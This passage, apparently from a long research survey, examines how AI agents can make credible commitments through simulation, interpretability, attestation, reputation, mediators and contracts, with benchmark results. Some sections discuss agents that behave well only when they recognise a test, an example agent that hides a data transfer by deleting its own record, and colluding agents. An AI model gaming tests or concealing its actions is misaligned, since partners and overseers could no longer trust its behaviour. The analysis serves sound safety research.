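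A real partner would also have to estimate how often an agent defects from repeated runs. To be 95% confident that the agent defects less than 1% of the time, the partner needs 299 runs in a row without a defection. For less than 0.1%, it needs 2,995.

### Agents that recognise a test

All these results assume that the agent can't tell a simulation from a real deal, or can't act on the difference. An agent that could do both would cooperate in every simulation and defect in the real deal.

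Current models can often tell whether they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) had 12 models judge whether records of AI conversations and tasks came from a test or from real use. The four open-source models scored 0.78 to 0.81, where guessing would score 0.5. A score of 0.8 means that, given one record of each kind, a model would rate the test as more test-like about 80% of the time. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a developer's finding that a Claude model's internal activity was consistent with recognising a test in about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, but in under 1% of real conversations.

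An agent may recognise a test without behaving differently in it. Even if an agent behaved well only in the tests it recognised, and it recognised 26% of them, it would have about a 1.8% chance (0.26³) of passing three independent tests. Testing is therefore still useful when agents recognise some tests. An agent that defected only when it was almost certain that a deal was real would be much harder to catch.

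Partners can't rely on remarks such as "this is probably a test" to tell whether an agent knows it is being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a new language model, notes that the absence of such remarks is not evidence that the model is unaware.

One way to make tests harder for an agent to recognise is to make them look like ordinary work. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) used three measures of how readily GPT-5.2 recognised tests. In simulated everyday use, all three were within 2.6 times their level in real use, and they were much higher in traditional tests.

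A long-term partner worries most about the rare occasions when the agent could gain a great deal by cheating. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that models could reasonably suspect a test in high-stakes tasks, because developers probably don't yet deploy them on such tasks. The tests that matter most to the partner are therefore the hardest to disguise as real tasks.

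### Cooperating with a similar agent

Another approach relies on how closely the agent resembles one's own, without predicting it in detail. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues analyse agents that see only one number, which measures how differently the two make the decision at hand.

In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cooperates gives up 1 point so that the other gains 3. Each principal chooses a threshold for its agent. The agents then receive a reported difference, which is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1, and an agent cooperates if this difference is no greater than its threshold. If both principals choose a threshold of 1, both agents always cooperate and each principal gets 3 points, compared with 1 if both agents defected.

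Suppose one principal lowers its threshold to 0.9 so that its agent can sometimes defect. The gap between the two thresholds is now 0.1, so each agent sees 0.1 plus the random amount. The first agent defects if this exceeds 0.9, which happens 20% of the time, and the other defects if it exceeds 1, which happens 10% of the time. The first principal gains 0.2 points from its own agent's defections and loses 0.3 from the other's, so it does worse than before. Lowering the threshold makes its agent less similar to the other agent, which responds by sometimes defecting.

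The researchers prove that one number of this kind can support every outcome that giving agents full access to each other's code can. Under certain conditions on the measure and the game, the best equilibrium also gives both sides the same payoff, which avoids the lopsided agreements possible between programs that read each other's code.

Neural networks reached such agreements only when they were first trained to cooperate. In a more complex dilemma, full cooperation scored −1 and full defection −5. Networks that started from random settings and took turns learning the best reply to each other generally ended up defecting, and none of 26 runs produced cooperation. When the researchers first trained each network to cooperate with copies of itself and defect against random opponents, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The average score was about −2.77 because the networks unlearned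 some of their cooperation when they began adapting to each other.

### Language models and similarity scores

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine language models that they were playing a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with an agent that had a given percentage of similarity to them. Six always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, where it did so in 70% of its choices, and went back to defecting at higher levels. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

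The models that cooperated mostly gave selfish reasons. Many treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and assumed that it would otherwise defect. In the dilemma with payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, cooperating earns an average of 2 points times the score and defecting earns 1 point, so cooperating is better if the score is above 50%. GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason that its choice could not affect the other player's, which makes defecting better even against an exact copy. Philosophers disagree about which kind of reasoning is right.

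The danger is that a model may cooperate because of a score that means nothing. The researchers told five of the models which data the score supposedly came from, including rolls of a die and tosses of a coin. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B treated those scores as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time when the score was 100%. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to random scores much as they did to meaningful ones. (Kundu and colleagues cite a finding that people are more helpful to strangers who share their birthday.)

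They then measured the five models' similarity on real questions in two ways. The first was usually how often two models gave the same answers. For the second, each model read its partner's answers and reasoning, without seeing its own, and estimated how similar the two models were. The models then played the dilemma knowing the resulting score. The table shows their average payoffs, where 1 point means that everyone defected and 2 that everyone cooperated.

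| Questions compared | Score from answers | Score estimated by the models |
|---|---|---|
| Expert knowledge | 1.02 | 1.62 |
| Puzzles in decision theory | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Personality | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Moral choices | 1.73 | 1.73 |

The models rated each other as 62% to 99% similar, even on the expert questions, where their answers often differed. Their estimates depended more on which model was judging than on which one it judged. So if a buyer's agent says that the supplier's agent thinks much as it does, the buyer has learned little about the supplier.

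Even an accurate similarity score is useful only if it measures the right thing. Two agents may agree on moral dilemmas but differ over whether to defect. If Gemini 3 Flash met GPT-5.4 mini and both saw a score of 90%, Gemini would probably cooperate and get nothing, while GPT would defect and get 3 points. A score also applies only to the models as measured, and either firm may change its model in the following years. Kundu and colleagues also warn that similar agents may collude against their users or others.

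### Showing only what is needed

Running or comparing agents can reveal more than their owners want to share. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, show why this can prevent an agreement that both sides want. Two countries are close to war over some territory, and the first offers to divide it. It thinks the second country's army is probably weak, so it makes a low offer, and the second country fights if its army is strong. War harms both, so both would gain if the second country could prove its strength.

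Inspectors could confirm that the second country's army is strong, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Without that knowledge, the first country wouldn't risk a sneak attack, because it would lose more from choosing the wrong place than it would gain from choosing the right one. The second country therefore refuses the inspection, and the war goes ahead.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is to make disclosure conditional. Each side commits to reveal its information only if the other side's commitment device will reveal its own information and act as agreed. Otherwise it reveals nothing and punishes the other side. They prove that the two sides can then reach any efficient outcome that each prefers to being punished.

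They also wrote a program that does this. It is based on Oesterheld's program, which sometimes cooperates outright and otherwise simulates its opponent. If the chance ε of cooperating outright is 1%, a cheater can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game, and if ε is 5%, at most about 11%. The program gets no information about how deep it is in a chain of simulations, because a program that could detect it was being simulated could cooperate there and defect in the real decision.

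DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents use a secure box. Each agent puts a copy of itself inside, and the copies inspect each other's full code but can report only what the agents' commitments allow. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. A buyer and a supplier could use such a box to find out whether any price suits both, without either learning the other's limit. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that current AI systems lack the transparency and ability to commit that their theory requires.

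An agent might also show everything if the other side commits to forgetting it. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) applies this idea to selling information, where a buyer wants to see the information before paying but has no reason to pay after seeing it. If the buyer's agent inspects the information on a machine that erases the agent's memory unless it buys, the seller can safely show it, as long as the machine works as intended.

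### Reading the network's insides

Copies in a secure box would still have to understand each other. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that separately trained neural networks could do so unless their developers coordinated. Interpretability research tries to work out what a network is doing from its internal activity. As the finding about test recognition shows, it can detect things the model may not have written down. A partner with access to signs of test recognition could give less weight to any test in which they appeared.

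Detecting that a model has recognised a test is much easier than establishing that it intends to keep a promise. An agent in a five-year supply agreement may not yet have any intention about a situation that arises in the third year. Its behaviour then will depend on its instructions, its records and the messages it receives, so even a perfect reading of the network today would show only how it tends to respond.

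Leskelä argues in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that when future AI systems negotiate with each other, being able to interpret an agent's decisions doesn't mean being able to verify what it will do in a particular negotiation. Verification is especially hard if the agent is more capable than the inspector or has opposed interests. Examining the agent part by part may not help either, because it could use trustworthy parts for dishonest ends.

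The agent may also have acted before the inspection in ways that examining it would not reveal. Suppose a supplier's agent sets up an automatic transfer of the buyer's data to another company, then deletes its own record of doing so. An inspector who examined the agent would find nothing wrong, because the transfer no longer involves it. To find the transfer, the inspector would have to examine everything the agent could have changed, which may be far more than the agent itself.

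Leskelä therefore regards it as a fundamental question whether hiding intentions is easier or harder than detecting them. If hiding is easier, inspection will mostly reassure partners who are easily fooled. Several agents could together build a much more powerful system to judge their commitments, but this would be expensive, and even a far more capable system might not understand a large network. Leskelä notes, for example, that researchers still can't fully explain the behaviour of a worm with 302 neurons.

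A reader commenting on the forum version of *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* argues that the worm is a poor comparison for a neural network. Researchers know how the worm's neurons are connected but, as far as the commenter knows, not how strong the connections are, whereas an inspector with a copy of a neural network has every weight. The commenter thinks it at least somewhat likely that one advanced AI could verify another's commitment, because examining a network may be easier than disguising its intentions.

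An inspector can run a copy of the agent thousands of times, changing one detail at a time and looking inside it during each run, while the agent has to appear honest in every run. But a dishonest developer can choose how to train the network and can rehearse the inspection in advance. Nobody has shown whether the inspector or the developer has the advantage, and the answer may change as models become more capable.

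Kovařík and colleagues point out that a firm that wants others to trust its agent can make the agent easier to analyse, or pay part of the cost of analysis, while a firm with hostile aims can make the analysis harder. A firm's refusal to help can therefore be evidence of hostile aims, although it may also refuse in order to protect trade secrets.

### Confirming which model is running

An inspection is of little use if the other firm then runs a different model. Attestation lets a computer prove what it is running. The model runs in a protected part of a chip, where the machine's owner can't read or alter it. The chip calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the model changes, and signs it with a secret key. A partner who has the hash of the inspected model can check whether the two match.

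Confidential computing is already practical. Schlegel and Sun cite a 2024 study that found it slowed jobs on Nvidia's Hopper chips by at most 7%. But researchers have extracted secrets from such chips by observing side effects like the timing of memory access, and the partner also has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

A proof of inference would remove the need to trust the manufacturer. It is a mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular output, and anyone can check it without seeing the weights. Producing such a proof for a large model takes far more computation than running the model, so attestation is the more realistic choice for most dealings between firms.

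Attestation shows what is running now, so a long-term partner would need a new attestation with each important decision. If the supplier updated its model in the third year, the hash would change and the buyer would know to test the agent again. The commenter who defended inspection also suggested that an agent could commit in advance to using one network, for example through a blockchain (a shared record that no single party can change). But the firm would have to keep using a model that might be outdated or turn out to have a dangerous flaw.

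The hash also has to cover the agent's instructions and tools, since the same model can behave very differently with another prompt. Even then, it covers only what is inside the protected part of the chip. If the clinic's outside agent copied the patient records to another server before moving to the attested machine, the clinic would receive valid proof that the right model had deleted the right files, even though the copy was still on the other server.

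## Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

A buyer can rely on a supplier's agent without knowing how the agent works, as long as the supplier would lose more by cheating than it would gain. Firms have long used four arrangements to make cheating unprofitable. They deal with the same partner repeatedly, look up how a partner has treated others, let a third party act for both sides, or sign a contract that makes a party pay if it cheats. In theory, each of these also works between two agents that care only about their own payoffs.

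### Dealing with the same partner again

Suppose two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma over and over, and after every round there is a chance δ that they will play another. Each cooperates until somebody defects and then defects in every later round, a strategy known as grim trigger. Two such players earn 2 points a round, so each collects 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … on average, which comes to 2 / (1 − δ). A player who defects at once gets 3 points and then 1 in every later round, which comes to 3 + δ / (1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

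2 / (1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ / (1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ has to be at least 1/2.

A cheat gains 1 point now and loses 1 point in each later round, and the average number of later rounds is δ / (1 − δ). Cooperation holds if the gain from cheating is no greater than the loss per later round times that average. In the trust game, the trustee gains 10 points by keeping the money and then loses 6 a round, so δ has to be at least 0.625.

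This arrangement needs no outside enforcer. Once both players are defecting, a player who returned to cooperation alone would drop from 1 point to 0, so each has good reason to carry out the retaliation it threatened. Game theorists call such an equilibrium subgame perfect, meaning that no player gains by departing from it, even after someone has cheated. But defecting from the first round onward is also a subgame perfect equilibrium, so repetition makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it. Cooperation can also break down if the players know which round is the last.

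### Accidents and forgiveness

Grim trigger works badly when agents make mistakes. If each player defects by accident in 1% of rounds, at least one of them does so in 1.99% of rounds (1 − 0.99²), so permanent retaliation starts after about 50 rounds on average. With one delivery a week, a five-year supply agreement would break down after about a year, even though both firms wanted it to continue. The chance of getting through all 260 weeks without an accident is about 0.5%.

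Tit-for-tat is milder but doesn't solve the problem. After one slip, the two players take turns retaliating, so each alternates between 3 points and 0, an average of 1.5. This goes on until a second slip, which is as likely to leave both defecting as to bring back cooperation.

The players can do better by retaliating for a fixed number of rounds and then cooperating again. One round is too short, because the cheat gains 1 point and loses at most 1 point in the next round, when a point is worth slightly less. Two rounds are enough if δ + δ² is at least 1, which is true when δ is above about 0.62. With a 1% error rate, two players who retaliate for two rounds cooperate in about 94% of rounds. So a partner in a long agreement should forgive accidents, but not so quickly that cheating becomes profitable.

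An agent that has defected by mistake can also help to end the retaliation. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) describes simulated agents that count their own offences and, above some number, apologise or punish themselves at a cost. Cooperation thrived when these agents made amends only to partners that would do the same. It did not emerge when they made amends to every partner, because agents that never made amends exploited them.

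### When the stakes rise

If δ is 0.8, a player expects four more rounds, so the threat of retaliation is worth 4 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Now suppose one round has payoffs five times as large as usual. Defecting in that round gains 5 points, so a selfish player defects, even if it has cooperated a hundred times before.

Leskelä argues that repetition is unreliable when the stakes grow over time. Most agents would prefer to be honest while little is at stake, whatever they mean to do later, so early honesty reveals little about their intentions. The problem is worse if the largest prize is the chance to eliminate the other players, because an agent that expects no further dealings has no reputation to protect.

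A commenter on the forum version of *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* replied that this reasoning partly undermines itself. If honesty in small matters convinces nobody, dishonest agents will stop bothering with it, which makes it better evidence. In a market where half the suppliers are opportunists, a buyer learns nothing from small kept promises if every opportunist keeps them too. If only a quarter of the opportunists keep them, a supplier that does has an 80% chance of being reliable. How many opportunists do so depends on how hard small promises are to keep, and an AI agent may be able to keep them with very little effort.

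The commenter's second point is more useful in practice. Early on, partners can arrange to settle important matters through many small decisions instead of a few large ones. For example, a buyer who pays $1.2 million in advance for a year's supplies gives the supplier a strong reason to disappear. A buyer who pays $100,000 a month risks only a twelfth as much at a time, and a supplier who disappears would lose the remaining payments. This doesn't work for promises that a single failure breaks for good, such as a clinic's promise to keep a patient's records private.

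### Trust as a way to save on checking

To retaliate, a player has to know what its partner did, and finding out can take a lot of effort. In a 2021 model that Han describes, some agents check less often once they trust their partner. They check every round at first. After a certain number of rounds of mutual cooperation, they check only some of the time, and they keep cooperating as long as they find no defection. These agents did better than tit-for-tat players when checking reduced payoffs by more than a negligible amount. Han argues that checking will often be harder with AI agents than with people, because AI agents' actions are less transparent and the agents are less able to explain them.

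In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a partner can deter cheating without checking every round. If it checks each round with probability c and permanently retaliates against any defection it finds, a cheat gains 1 point for certain and loses δ / (1 − δ) points with probability c. Cheating is therefore unprofitable if c is at least (1 − δ) / δ. With δ = 0.8, the partner has to check a quarter of the rounds, and with δ = 0.99, about one in a hundred. If each check lowers the partner's payoff by 0.1 points, checking a quarter of the rounds instead of all of them raises its average from 1.9 to 1.975 points a round.

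The checks have to be unpredictable, because an agent that knew when they would come could cheat in between. They deter only agents that respond to incentives. If the partner checked one round in a hundred, a hijacked agent, or one that had lost its record of the promise, would go undetected for about 100 rounds on average. To guard against these failures, a partner has to check more often than deterrence requires.

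### Reputation

Many agents will never deal with the same partner twice, but they can still have a reason to cooperate if later partners can see how they behaved. Before buying from a stranger online, for example, people read what earlier buyers wrote. The calculation is the same as for repetition, except that a different partner retaliates, so reputation works only if the record reaches the agent's next partners.

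The simplest kind of record, which game theorists call a first-order record, lists only what the agent did. On such a record, punishing a cheat looks the same as cheating. Suppose agent A has cheated several partners and agent B, knowing this, defects against A. Agent C sees only that B defected and may refuse to cooperate with B. B would therefore have done better to cooperate with A, and if every agent reasons like this, nobody punishes A. An agent that always cooperates, even with known cheats, avoids this risk to its reputation but still benefits from other agents' willingness to punish.

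A higher-order record also shows whom the agent was dealing with, what those partners had done before, and so on. Agents can then apply a rule called standing. Everyone starts out good, and an agent becomes bad only by defecting against a good partner. Good agents cooperate with each other and defect against bad ones. Tewolde and colleagues prove that this rule supports cooperation in a subgame perfect equilibrium if the chance of another round is high enough. With only a first-order record, they prove a weaker result, in which the players might not want to carry out the punishments they threaten.

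The rule requires every agent to be able to trace the whole history and judge it the same way. If two firms disagree about whether a late delivery was a breach, everyone who deals with either of them later has to decide who was right. Tewolde and colleagues add that a few uncooperative agents might be enough to spoil cooperation for everyone. People seem to manage with less information, and experiments suggest they mostly judge others by a first-order record of their past actions.

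Reputation also depends on agents keeping their records. If an agent can cheat, drop its name and return under a new one without penalty, it never faces retaliation. Other agents can protect themselves by treating newcomers worse, for instance by asking for a deposit. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the penalty for taking a new name would have to exceed the 1 point gained by cheating. Honest newcomers face the same penalty, which makes it harder for them to enter the market.

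Firms can start new copies of an AI agent in seconds, so a record of past behavior is much more useful if it is attached to the firm rather than the agent. A reputation system for AI agents would also need to record changes of model, because an old model's record is weak evidence of how a new model will behave.

### Letting a mediator act

A mediator is a third party that acts for any player who asks it to. It announces in advance what it will do in every case. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it could announce that if both players delegate their move to it, it will cooperate for both, and if only one does, it will defect for that player. The table shows what a player gets from each choice.

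| | Other player delegates | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Cooperate** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than either alternative. It is better than defecting if the other player also delegates, and equally good otherwise. A player who delegates doesn't have to predict or trust the other, because the mediator makes the conditional commitment that neither could make alone. This works even if the two players meet only once.

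The trust game and the Traveler's Dilemma are harder to solve with a mediator. According to Tewolde and colleagues, no mediator of the kind they tested can make delegating the best choice in either game regardless of what the other player does. Delegating is still the best choice for a player who expects the other to delegate. Everyone defecting remains an equilibrium in all these games.

The mediator must know who has delegated before it acts, keep to its published plan, and control the decision, so that a player can't delegate and then act independently. It doesn't need any power over players who stay outside, and it doesn't have to judge who behaved badly. Mutual defection gives a player 1 point. Delegating to an honest mediator brings it 2, but a mediator that secretly favoured the other side could leave it with 0. The possible gain and loss here are both 1 point, so by the threshold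 formula a player should delegate only if the chance that the mediator is honest is above one half. The threshold would be much higher for a mediator that controlled a firm's bank account.

### Paying for what each side does

A contract in this sense changes the payoffs by making players transfer points to each other depending on what they do, without creating any new points. Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma agree that anyone who defects gives the other 1.5 points.

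| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **First player defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now better by half a point whatever the other player does. Any payment above 1 point makes cooperating the better choice. A payment above 2 points would tempt a player who had cooperated to provoke a breach, much as a deposit paid to the cheated investor would.

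Contracts can also make agreements possible that the other devices can't. In one example from Tewolde and colleagues, a player can either give its partner 10 points and get nothing, or take 1 point and leave its partner with nothing. It takes the 1 point, and no threat of retaliation would make it prefer to get nothing. If the partner agrees to give it 5 points in return for the 10, both end up with 5.

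A contract takes effect only if both sides accept its terms. Tewolde and colleagues cite a proof that one-sided promises of payment do not produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The need for consent also makes contracts a poor tool for threats. Leskelä remarks that a kidnapper could hardly hire a lawyer to write an enforceable contract binding the kidnapper to kill the hostages unless somebody paid. Simple automatic devices, which need nobody's consent, suit threats much better.

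The enforcer of a contract has more to do than a mediator. It has to find out what each side did, take the money from whoever owes it, and resist offers to let the debtor off. Each of these can fail:

- A buyer may never learn that a supplier's agent passed its prices to a competitor, so no payment falls due.
- The debtor may have nothing to pay with. An AI agent usually owns no money, so its principal has to be liable.
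- The damage may be of a kind that money doesn't repair, such as a leak of medical records.

Arranging a contract also has a cost. In simulations that Han reports, some agents paid a cost to propose a deal before each game, and anyone who accepted it and then defected owed compensation. These agents reached substantial levels of cooperation when the benefit of cooperating justified the cost of the arrangement, and did best when they insisted on sharing that cost. High compensation eliminated agents that accepted deals without intending to keep them. Agents that accepted deals but never proposed any, to avoid the cost, did not take over because they defected against one another, while proposers cooperated with one another. Prior agreements also led to more cooperation than punishing defectors without an agreement.

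### How the devices compare in practice

CoopEval, the benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, compares all four devices on the same games. It uses the same six models that the researchers had tested without any device, counting Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning as two. Every model played every other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Traveler's Dilemma, the trust game and a three-player public goods game, and the models made more than 50,000 decisions. The prompts gave the actions neutral labels so that a model could not simply recognise the name of a game.

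The devices worked as follows:

- **Repetition.** The same players met for 15 rounds and could see the last three. The prompt gave an 80% chance of another round, and the researchers gave later rounds less weight accordingly.
- **Reputation.** The players changed partners every round. In one version they saw a first-order record of their new partner, and in the other a higher-order record.
- **Mediator.** Each player designed a mediator, all players voted on the designs, and everyone could then delegate to the winner.
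- **Contract.** Each player proposed a payment for each action. The players voted, and the winning contract took effect only if all of them signed it.

The table shows the average scores, on a scale where 0 means that everyone defected and 1 that everyone cooperated.

| Device | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust game | Average | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
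| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, first-order | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 | – |
| Reputation, higher-order | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 | – |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Contracts performed best on average, mostly because the other mechanisms did badly in the public goods game, where three players have to cooperate. Repetition worked best in the trust game, although it needs no enforcer. Reputation made no difference in the Traveler's Dilemma.

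A high average can hide an unequal division. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned from full cooperation, because its partners had signed contracts that required them to pay it. GPT-4o scored 0.45 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues say that Claude was sometimes overly nice, though its results varied widely from run to run. A firm whose agent negotiates contracts badly can therefore lose money even when everyone cooperates.

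The last column shows what happened when the researchers simulated a market in which users switch to the models that earn the most. The models started with equal shares, and over 1,000 steps the more successful ones gained share. With no device, this drove out GPT-4o, the only model that still cooperated fairly often, and the average score fell from 0.072 to 0.021. With repetition, mediators or contracts, it rose to almost 1. (The researchers could not run this calculation for reputation, because the players kept changing partners.)

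This is encouraging because it suggests that competition can favour cooperative agents when a device is in place. But the models did not learn during the simulation. The score rose because models that handled a device badly lost market share. A real firm has to deal with whatever agents its partners use. The simulation also did not allow new models to enter, such as one trained to exploit the others.

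### Why equal guarantees gave unequal results

Tewolde and colleagues prove that if some outcome is better for every player than a Nash equilibrium of the original game, the players can reach it in a subgame perfect equilibrium under repetition, reputation, mediators or contracts. For repetition and reputation, the result requires that another round be likely enough. Yet the average scores ranged from 0.227 to 0.801.

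The theorem shows that a cooperative equilibrium exists, but not that agents will find it, and mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the devices differ in how easily an agent can see what they change and use that to make a good decision. A player who has signed a good contract only has to read the new payoffs, whereas a player with a reputation record has to predict a stranger's next move from its past and anticipate how later strangers will interpret the player's own record. In the reputation games, 58% of the models' explanations mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies, far more than with any other device.

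Proposing and voting also made contracts and mediators less dependent on every model being strong, because the group needed only one good design. Cooperation was at least as good as defection, whatever the others did, under 81% of the proposed contracts in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 94% in the public goods game. Most votes produced at least one proposal that every player approved. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B did not always delegate to the winning mediator, which explains why mediators scored lower than contracts at first and about the same after selection.

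Contracts were not easier in the Stag Hunt, in which players who expect each other to cooperate have no reason to defect. Reputation brought almost full cooperation in this game, while contracts were the only device that failed to solve the problem for GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. Tewolde and colleagues think contracts may be too complicated for weaker models, especially in games more complex than the ones they tested.

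The guarantees were also less equal in the experiment than in the theorem. The proof for reputation needs a higher-order record that goes back to the beginning, but the models saw only the last three rounds. For a truncated record, the researchers prove only the weaker kind of equilibrium, and only if the record is long enough. The models also had no agreed rule for judging each other, such as the standing rule that the proof uses. In the Traveler's Dilemma and the public goods game, every model except the two Geminis undercut or withheld its contribution in 50% to 100% of first rounds, so the records were bad from the start.

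The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history yet. Partners without a history appeared only in the first round, when nobody had seen any cheating, so we can't infer much from this about how agents treat newcomers who arrive later. If agents in a real market did favour newcomers in this way, an honest agent would gain by changing its name.

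The models may not have responded to repetition for the reason the theory gives. Cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma hardly changed when the chance of another round varied between 70% and 90%, but cooperation is an equilibrium at any chance above one half. A test at 30%, where a selfish player should defect, would show whether the models take the future into account or cooperate regardless of it. With reputation, a lower chance of another round tended to produce more cooperation, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

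### What the experiment left out

Enforcement in CoopEval was free and never failed. The mediator always worked as designed, the payments always arrived, and the records were always true and complete. A real enforcer charges, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma no player would pay more than the 1 point that cooperation adds. Leskelä makes the same point about a large central system that would verify the commitments of advanced AIs. Agents would keep paying for it only while the gains from the commitments it made possible exceeded its cost.

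The models were playing for their own points, but nobody had instructed or trained them to deceive the others, forge a record or write a contract with a hidden trap. Tewolde lists deceptive and exploitative opponents as subjects of ongoing work, along with collusion, in which agents use the same devices to cooperate against outsiders. He proposes that designers publish a "mechanism card" for each device, like the model cards AI companies publish, listing its requirements, guarantees, test results and known failures. A firm choosing a mediator would find such a card useful if it included tests in which the mediator itself failed.

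The games were also short, and their payoffs stayed the same. Under contracts and mediators, the players made a single decision. Under repetition, the longest game had 15 rounds, which would be less than four months of a weekly supply agreement. The players knew every action and its payoff before they agreed, so they could write a contract that covered every case. Two firms signing a five-year agreement cannot list every case, and the contract may require something that neither would have agreed to if they had foreseen it.

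## When a commitment should give way

Suppose a court asks the clinic to preserve its patient records, and the clinic tells the outside agent to wait a month before deleting them. A rigid agent deletes them on the agreed day anyway, keeping its word but harming the only party the promise was meant to protect. A robust agent does what the clinic asks, though it would ignore a stranger's email telling it to keep the records.

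### Grounds for release

The simplest reason to release an agent from a promise is that the party it made the promise to no longer wants it kept. The clinic wanted the deletion for its own benefit, so it can waive the deletion.

A commitment should also give way when circumstances change in a way for which both sides would have agreed to an exception. One test is to imagine asking them about the change on the day they signed. If steel becomes 20% more expensive, a supplier with a fixed-price contract loses money, but the buyer signed to avoid that risk and would not have agreed to an exception. If the only port closes for a month, both would probably have said that deliveries could wait.

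Finally, keeping the promise might cause serious harm. A supplier's agent that finds tomorrow's batch of medicine contaminated should not ship it, even if the buyer's agent insists on the delivery date. The buyer can't waive this objection, because the harm would fall on patients who never agreed to the deal.

The last two grounds require judgement, and the agent making it often gains from being released. An agent that wrongly excuses itself one time in a hundred is as unreliable as one that forgets its promise that often. An agent that thinks it is excused should therefore tell its partner at once and choose an action that can still be undone, such as holding back the shipment. Even if the agent is excused from acting, its principal may still have to pay for the loss.

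### Whose word counts

Even release, the simplest ground for dropping a commitment, causes trouble when several people can talk to the same agent. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* proposes that only the creditor (the person to whom the agent owes the promise), someone the creditor has named, or someone the operator's policy authorises can release the agent. If the agent has promised Alice that it will book a room, her manager can't cancel the booking on rank alone, but a junior colleague can if Alice has left the decision to him.

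If a colleague reports that Alice has cancelled, the agent should ask Alice. If anyone says that the room is closed on Friday, the agent should check, because a person needs no special authority to supply a fact. If Alice cancels and a colleague then says to go ahead after all, the agent should not make the booking, because only someone who could release the agent from the promise can revive it.

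The researchers tested this in a simulated company chat. Alice asks the assistant to do something once a condition holds, such as booking a room when the agenda is final, and the assistant promises to do it. Later somebody cancels, and eventually a bot announces that the condition holds. Fifteen versions of the story differ in who cancels and how. Combining these with eight tasks, three wordings, a short or long wait, and whether there was a written policy gave 1,440 episodes. The results come from the 1,080 episodes not used to tune the prompts. The table shows percentages for the runs without a policy.

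| Model | Carried out a promise after a valid release | Dropped a promise after an invalid release, without asking | Dropped a promise nobody had cancelled | Obeyed a bystander who revived a promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67 | 18 | 8 | 94 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53 | 19 | 8 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 61 | 64 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 58 | 36 | 72 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4 | 64 | 31 | 72 |
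| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0 | 28 | 17 | 8 |

The smaller models tended to keep promises that Alice had released them from. Typically, the model answered "Understood. I won't book Maple for Friday," but then lost track of the cancellation and booked the room a few turns later, when the agenda became final.

The larger models kept track of the promise but let almost anyone cancel it directly. Qwen3.8-27B dropped it in 89% of runs after a direct cancellation by a colleague and 97% after one by the manager. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the figures were 83% and 100%. GPT-6.1 Sol's average in the table is much lower because it usually asked Alice when a colleague only hinted at cancelling or when the message came from a bot. Every figure includes runs in which the model forgot the promise, and Llama's 61% is no higher than its rate when nobody had cancelled. One of the six test tasks was faulty because Alice never supplied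 the text the assistant was to post, but excluding it does not change the conclusions.

A one-paragraph policy stating who may cancel fixed most of this for the larger models. GPT-6.1 Sol's overall accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. The policy did little for Qwen3.5-9B, which still carried out 62% of the promises it had been released from. For GPT-6 Luna, that rate rose from 21% to 49%.

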